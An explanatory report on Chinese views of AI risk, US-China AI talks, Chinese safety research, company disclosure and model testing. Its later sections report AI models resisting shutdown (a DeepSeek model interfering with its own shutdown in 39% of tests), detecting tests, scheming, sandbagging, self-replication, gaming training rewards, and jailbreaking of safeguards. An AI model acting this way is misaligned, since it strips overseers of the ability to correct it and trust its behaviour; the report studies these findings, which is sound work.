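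Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who helped write the Beijing AI Principles, and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months later, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could lead to human extinction in the near and long term.

Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of Chinese-language speeches and papers, reports that he signed the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models larger than GPT-4 for six months. Huang later said that it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear, but his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai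 AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does a good deal of safety work.

Zhang Bo, a founder of China's AI field, worries that the two goals conflict. He thinks intelligent machines need some freedom, so people cannot make them completely obedient. In 2022 he said people had already lost control of neural networks, even though they were still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the danger.

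Thomas Mahnken, of the defence think tank CSBA, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 of a suspicion that there was "no parallel conversation" in China about AI's risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives good reason to doubt a more cautious claim, that the scientists are performing for foreigners. Most of the speeches were in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Some speakers may still want to look like far-sighted members of a global elite. Others may avoid views that the Party would dislike, so the public record probably understates disagreement with official policy.

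China has plenty of sceptics too. Sheehan says that Chinese specialists have long doubted the American scenario of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, perhaps because China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than by the United States. Gewirtz rejected that explanation because he knows of no government more inclined to plan for catastrophe than Xi's. He thinks Chinese officials doubted that AI added much to existing weapons, and that their view may be changing.

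Anthropic's Mythos, a powerful model capable of hacking, seems to have worried Chinese officials more quickly than years of warnings from Chinese scientists did. When Anthropic released it to a limited group in spring 2026, officials first treated it as American hype or a pretext for restricting China's access, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Some then began to worry that American companies could build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed.

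Those scientists' influence on policy is hard to measure. Xi wrote personally to Yao in June 2024, but the letter praised Yao's teaching and shows only that he has standing. ChinaTalk reports that Zhou leads a new working group on technical standards for AI safety. That position matters more than Yao's standing, though ministries decide which standards become binding.

### The case that Beijing will not bargain

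Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he argued that China would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. But he thinks Beijing is more afraid of falling further behind the United States, which he estimates is about eight months ahead, and sees safety talks as a way to get American technology.

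McGuire's main evidence is the meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the only official talks on AI risk that the two governments had held. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared dangers, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. McGuire also points to China's reluctance to accept arms control. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe Soviet concessions helped weaken the Soviet Union. China has also never had a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which Washington and Moscow took only nine months to sign their first agreements on a hotline and nuclear tests.

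McGuire would limit the talks to safety and tighten chip controls until the American lead reaches 18 to 24 months. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would fear being caught if it cheated.

This argument is stronger than the claim that China does not care, and it differs from that claim because McGuire expects Beijing to accept limits once they serve its interests. Its main weakness is that he says any agreement today would be impossible to verify, yet relies on better American models to detect cheating later without explaining how. His account of Geneva comes from the American side, but Gewirtz, who served in the same administration, broadly supports it. Gewirtz says China at first gave the idea of AI talks a "cold shoulder", then changed its mind when it saw that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.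 China may well leave the talks, therefore, if they start to work against its interests.

### Talks and limits

| Meeting | Result | Limit on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | China and the United States both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | No |
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks on AI risk | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Yes, on one decision |
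| Paris summit, February 2025 | China signed the final statement, the United States did not | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to start a government dialogue | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans to stay involved in military uses of AI, by the American account | Unclear |

China has agreed to talks nearly every time, and has sent increasingly senior officials. A vice-minister went to the Bletchley summit, and a vice-premier went to the Paris summit as Xi's special representative. But the Paris statement mostly promoted AI development, so China gave up nothing by signing it, and the American refusal to sign is weak evidence that the US is careless about AI risk.

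The 2024 nuclear agreement is the exception. McGuire calls it sensible but "likely a class of one", arguing that neither country would willingly give up AI's advantages in any other military field. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, wants to build on it by adding Britain, France and Russia and agreeing detailed red lines. Even he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

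After Geneva, two years passed without another formal discussion of AI risk. China was only partly responsible. Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety, Gewirtz says, and Washington did not want a dialogue until Mythos alarmed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the new talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, but Beijing announced no agenda.

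At the September summit, the United States and China committed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the new AI communication channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such channels can stop an accident from turning into a conflict, even if neither country slows its AI development.

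*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. Neither president offered to hold back a model. Washington also introduced new curbs on AI chips around the time of the meeting, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026). If refusing limits shows that a government does not take AI risk seriously, then the United States does not take it seriously either. McGuire's plan would not change the American position soon, because it requires nothing of American developers until China is much further behind.

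### Autonomous weapons

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI could become a second limit, but the public knows it mainly through Bessent, who has described it in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the first, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the version Thorbecke quotes, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would leave smaller strikes to machines. The line on AI that she quotes from China's official account does not mention the military, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

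China's older position has a similar gap. In 2018 its diplomats told UN talks in Geneva that they supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. China's working papers, the later of them from 2022, define an unacceptable weapon by five features: it is lethal, it works without human involvement, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that go beyond human expectations. An army has little use for a weapon it cannot stop or aim, so a ban using this definition would cover almost nothing an army wants to build. It would not cover a drone that chooses its own targets but can be switched off.

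China's record on wider agreements is mixed. It endorsed a call for responsible military AI at a conference in The Hague in 2023, but not a more detailed document that about 60 countries supported in Seoul the next year. It also abstained in December 2023 when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States supported. Western analysts doubt China's sincerity mainly because the People's Liberation Army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, with AI throughout its forces. In 2018 Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described Beijing's position as strategic ambiguity, which lets China gain diplomatic credit for backing a ban without giving up any weapons.

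China still warns other governments about the dangers of military AI. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the UN, urged governments to treat the technology cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reported.

### Why Beijing rejected the call to slow down

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the world, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

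Beijing responded to the part of Amodei's essay about chips. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The foreign ministry condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*). The ministry did not say whether China would slow down if others did. President Trump rejected a slowdown the same day, so neither government accepted the proposal.

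There is some evidence against the view that China does not care about the risk. Framework 3.0, published the same month as the foreign ministry's answer, gave examples of models escaping their tests. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, attacked Amodei but also included the argument that no "winner" of the race could escape AI's dangers. The foreign ministry's answer slightly supports the view that China does not care, because it did not engage with Amodei's warnings about runaway AI.

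Distrust of American motives explains the reply better. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The distrust extends beyond officials to the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post Zhang translated. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had favoured sharing incident reports and testing methods, but said that China would not be "folded passively" into rules that America wrote alone. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) likewise describes a government that wants an equal part in setting standards.

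The remaining explanation is confidence that the state could shut down a rogue AI, as The Straits Times imagined. That confidence may be why warnings of doom sound remote to many Chinese people, but it is a poor reason to ignore AI risks from abroad, because China cannot switch off a system that runs on American servers. Chen Yixin's essay, published the day before the foreign ministry spoke, was partly about that kind of threat.

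China's distrust may be an excuse for rejecting limits rather than the reason, since a government that never intended to slow down would also find it convenient to talk about hegemony. Amodei's proposal could not distinguish between the two, because it would have required China to accept both a slowdown and a permanent shortage of chips. An offer that bound both countries' laboratories equally and did not depend on new chip controls would be a better test.

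### What might persuade China to hold back

Beijing has already slowed its own technology companies when it thought something more important was at stake. Gewirtz recalls that it left the internet giants largely alone as long as they censored, then cracked down on the whole sector to reduce financial, social and political risks. He expects something similar with AI. Chinese regulators have also kept AI laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they badly wanted. Lee says officials delayed purchases of Nvidia's H200 AI chips because they feared dependence on American technology. This counts against the claim that China puts speed in AI above everything else, and is hard to reconcile with McGuire's description of a government that wants American technology above all. In the chip case, though, the aim was self-reliance rather than safety.

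Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industrial policy, thinks climate change shows how safety could also become a reason for China to accept limits on AI. For years China resisted binding emissions cuts because it needed energy for growth, and some Chinese commentators spoke of a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying how warming would affect China. Their 2006 report found that droughts and other changes already threatened the country's food supply and ecosystems. By 2011 clean technology was a core part of the five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy had faded, perhaps partly because of censorship. Chan (2026) concludes in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese leaders will act on large-scale AI risks when they see them as a danger to China rather than a foreign demand, even if they don't believe superintelligence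 is near.

The comparison explains the hostility to Amodei well, but it also suggests that change could be slow. In 2007, a year after the report, President Hu Jintao was still saying that developing countries must put growth first. China had helped to found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, so the change took about two decades. Clean technology also gave China new industries and reduced its need for imported oil, whereas a company that holds back a frontier model gets no such reward. A serious AI accident inside China might change leaders' minds faster than any study. McGuire also lists a disaster among the few things that could bring Beijing to bargain, though he thinks it reckless to wait for one.

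## What do Chinese researchers and companies do about safety in practice?

Chinese researchers now publish dozens of papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, several times as many as in early 2024. Chinese companies have done much less. None of the Chinese companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety policy had done so a year later, and few Chinese models come with published safety results. Chinese models are also easier to misuse than the best-protected American ones, but much of that gap comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are well ahead of other American companies too.

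### How much safety research China produces

The fullest record of Chinese AI safety work is *State of AI Safety in China*, a series of reports that Concordia AI began in October 2023. Concordia counts studies and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. The spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), explains that the count includes only work on large models or on AI models for science. This excludes many safety papers on smaller models, which is part of the reason interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, looked weak in that edition.

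Concordia identifies "key research groups" by looking at the last two or three people listed on each paper, who usually guided the work. In 2024 a group qualified if one of these people had at least three papers.

| Period | Frontier safety papers per month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 6, on average over seven months | 13, under a lower bar |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15, on average | 11 |
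| June 2025 | About 36 | No figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28, of which 20 are at universities |

The two most recent paper counts and the figure of 28 groups come from Concordia's July 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Output nearly quadrupled in two years, too large a change to be monthly noise. The counts do not show whether safety research grew faster than Chinese AI research as a whole, or how good the papers were. "Chinese" is also used loosely here, since the 2024 list included Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

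Nobody seems to have counted Western papers in the same way. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, roughly estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. He concludes that the two sides differ by some multiple rather than by orders of magnitude, though at the low end of his range there would be no gap.

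Chinese safety research covers similar topics to Western research. Chinese groups have published on whether models can copy themselves, whether they behave differently when they notice a test, and how they deceive users. When Tsinghua University opened an AI safety hub that July, speakers cited centres in London and Berkeley as examples to follow, and the research on display credited American and British groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Labenz also heard of a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to report daily on the American safety debate. This fits the view that Chinese developers quickly follow Western work on safety as well as capability, although adopting a research agenda still requires people who think it is important.

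Concordia has a reason to show the field as growing. It exists to encourage the safety work it counts, co-wrote the best-known Chinese framework for frontier risk, and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. But it has also published, in Chinese and English, some of the least flattering figures about Chinese models, so its reports are not simply promotion.

### Who does the research

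China has almost no independent nonprofit groups working on AI safety, the kind of organisation that started the field in the West. According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk that such researchers have "basically no money". Foreign nonprofits cannot easily do the work instead, because they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. Academics with conventional careers therefore do the research. They have stable posts and some access to officials, but less freedom than researchers at an American nonprofit to spend ten years on an unpopular idea.

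Shanghai AI Laboratory is the largest contributor and co-authored about one paper in ten in Concordia's 2026 count. It is backed by the government, and its main purpose is to support China's AI industry. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that safety is not the laboratory's stated focus, although it built a widely used platform for evaluating models and a safety benchmark, SALAD-Bench. The benchmark has more than 200 questions on categories such as biological and chemical harm, cyber attacks and psychological manipulation.

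The laboratory wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia. Under the framework, developers should rate risks by severity and likelihood, test for them and repeat the tests over time. Two rounds of test reports, versions 1.0 and 1.5, apply this method to seven areas. According to the project's website, AI45Lab, these include self-replication, AI research that escapes its developers' control, fraud by groups of AI agents, and scheming, which covers lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming in tests. The binding chatbot standard does not cover these dangers. But the framework comes from one laboratory, and companies do not have to follow it.

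The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit, calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found this description only partly accurate. The British and American institutes are government bodies that test models, whereas the Chinese association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and it showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

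The association matters more for the people in it than for its powers. It cannot require a company to let anyone test a model, but it can give worried experts a platform. Its people include Andrew Yao; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Singer and his co-authors think several of them are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, but that the government backed the association mainly to get a seat in international discussions. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association held the first main-stage session on safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

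CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, does some of the testing. Ding noticed that its regular benchmark had narrowed in early 2025, but AI Safety in China reported in 2026 that a new version again covers frontier risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes companies signing up for CAICT's assessments, so a company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away.

### What companies promised and what they published

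At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. By the summer of 2025, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also called compliance elsewhere "patchy". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including developers from the United States, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from mainland China.

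In December 2024, 17 companies signed a domestic pledge that closely follows the Seoul text. An industry alliance linked to CAICT organised it. The safety association took over the pledge in July 2025 and added slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second.

Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. Some evidence supports this. Companies deal with the CAC every week and sometimes every day, and in 2023 the government kept them from launching chatbots for about six months while it wrote the rules. That delay is also evidence against the claim that China never slows its AI companies, though the rules were mostly about content. The guess does not explain why companies signed a promise to publish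 standards.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues similarly report that Chinese laboratories treat safety largely as compliance. They also report that limits on chips leave less computing power for testing. If so, the export controls that Anthropic wants would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to fix one of the problems it complains about.

The most striking figures on disclosure come from SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm. It looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results:

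- 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model.
- Nine, or 1.1%, had one at or before launch.
- For 813, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all.

This is strong evidence that the companies publish little, but much weaker evidence that they test little, because they may test in private and have to assess a public chatbot before registering it. The percentage depends on what counts as a release. The nine companies have 857 models, about 95 each on average, so the total must include many small or specialised versions that nobody would expect to come with a full safety report. The count also goes back to 2021, before such reports were common. It covers only Chinese companies, so it does not show how far Western ones differ.

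Concordia found that five of ten companies had published any safety evaluation with a recent model, though even those five did not do so for every release. Anthropic's figure for 2025 was three of 13, so disclosure is probably spreading, though the two lists of companies differ. Labenz heard that older and larger companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group take safety work more seriously than the start-ups, perhaps because they have more to lose. He did not name anyone he spoke to, so his account is hard to check.

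### How well Western companies keep their promises

The best American disclosure goes well beyond this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's risks and tests, reported a long series of biological tests. The final rounds used the released version. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records these details for several companies.

Companies make much weaker promises about what they will do if the tests go badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks and found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of all its rivals would score 54%.

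Some of the promises have since weakened further. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted pledges to pause development in dangerous circumstances. Anthropic's policy originally required certain safeguards once a model reached a certain capability. Labenz notes that the latest version drops these hard conditions. Disclosure has also declined in general. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what large developers reveal, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

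So Western companies have a better record of publishing safety policies than of binding themselves to them. They are still ahead of the Chinese companies, because critics could compare two public documents and see what Anthropic had dropped. But their record weakens the argument that American companies can be trusted to restrain themselves while Chinese companies cannot.

### How Chinese models do in tests

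Concordia has tested models from both countries since 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises its first quarterly results, which covered 15 developers worldwide. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 for their safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models were the only families that stayed above 80 throughout. Models did worse on honesty, with four scoring above 80 and 30% scoring below 50.

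In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold because several models had crossed an important threshold. Concordia's monitor now covers cyber, biological, chemical, manipulation and loss-of-control risks in 47 models. It plots each model's safety against its capability, with a line for Zhou Bowen's principle that the two should rise together. Closed models, mostly American, are on or slightly above the line, while open-weight models, mostly Chinese, tend to fall below it.

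Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI reached a similar ranking by trying to break models' safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's were easier, and the Chinese models' were easier still. An organisation in Beijing and one in the United States used different methods and agree on the order, so Chinese safeguards are very probably weaker. But Labenz thinks most of the difference would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving the other American companies only slightly ahead. A comparison of national averages therefore reflects those two companies more than American attitudes to safety.

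Such comparisons can be unfair if testers run only the downloaded version of a Chinese model. A Chinese chatbot usually has a separate filter that checks its answers, which the download doesn't include. Labenz saw several apps begin to answer a sensitive question and then delete the text. Tests of closed American models normally include all of the company's defences. Concordia tries to reduce the problem by using companies' own online interfaces where it can, though these may lack some of the app's protections.

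The complete service, including its filter, is the right thing to test for ordinary users in China. Criminals and hostile governments can run the model without the filter, so tests of the risk they pose should use the bare model. The American government's jailbreak test of a DeepSeek model is most useful as evidence of what criminals could get from it, and is a poor guide to what users of DeepSeek's own app would see.

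In an unusual test inside China in October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations of its behaviour as an agent. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several of them, including scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. It still interfered with its own shutdown in 39% of tests after a warning, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow it. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money or special access, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. The evaluations included no American model for comparison, and serious failures of this kind have occurred at OpenAI and Anthropic too. A Chinese group was able to criticise one of the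 country's most celebrated companies by name, which is evidence against the idea that such criticism is forbidden.

### Why open weights make safety harder

Most leading Chinese models have open weights. The practice dates from the period after ChatGPT appeared, when many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Open release lets outside researchers inspect a model and lets poorer users run it without paying an American company. It also removes most of the developer's control. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot see what that person does or withdraw their access.

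*Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems of this kind and calls them a serious and growing threat to American security. Chinese researchers and officials who spoke to Labenz were less worried. They said the largest models are far too big for a laptop. One recent Kimi model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a person in a mental health crisis will not set it up at home. The researchers and officials expect other businesses to run such models, and in China those businesses must follow the rules for AI services.

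This is a reasonable answer for chatbots that encourage self-harm. It is less convincing for cyber attacks or biological weapons, since a criminal group or a government can rent the necessary computers. Chinese officials also seem confident that they could withdraw a dangerous model at home by pressuring cloud companies and having it delisted. Labenz finds that plausible inside China, but no other government has the same control over its internet. A model suppressed in China would remain available everywhere else, and a disease made with its help abroad could still reach China.

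Developers behind the frontier have another defence for releasing open models, which Meta seems to have relied on a few years ago. If a closed model with the same abilities has been public for a year without a disaster, an open version probably adds little danger. The argument gets weaker as the gap closes, and it fails if the leading company withheld its model from the public because of its abilities.

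Beijing has begun to weigh these risks against the benefits of open models for its technology industry. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought regulation might soon change because models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were quickly catching up with the frontier. China introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn, but AI Safety in China concluded in late October that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

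A technical solution might let Beijing avoid the choice. At an event around the World AI Conference, Chinese researchers presented a way to confine hazardous knowledge to certain parts of a model, so that a developer could switch off or remove those parts. Anthropic and the American company AE Studio have worked on a similar method. If this approach proves reliable, a company could publish a model without its most dangerous abilities, and removing a filter would not restore them. Someone with enough data and computing power might still train them back in.

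### The first signs of restraint

Several Chinese companies changed their safety practices in the autumn of 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in September that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages. Staged release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer's last chance to fix a problem comes before the weights are public. In October, the newsletter reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, and described DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their training rewards. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its model Hy4, which is much closer to American practice than the few results published with most Chinese releases.

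Moonshot went furthest, by reducing the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishing a document does little harm to a company's business, but a model that is worse at attacking computer systems may also be worse at the security work that customers pay for. Moonshot's decision is a small exception, limited to one company and one model, to the claim that Chinese developers always put capability first. All of these steps were voluntary, however, and a company under pressure from rivals could drop them with the next release.
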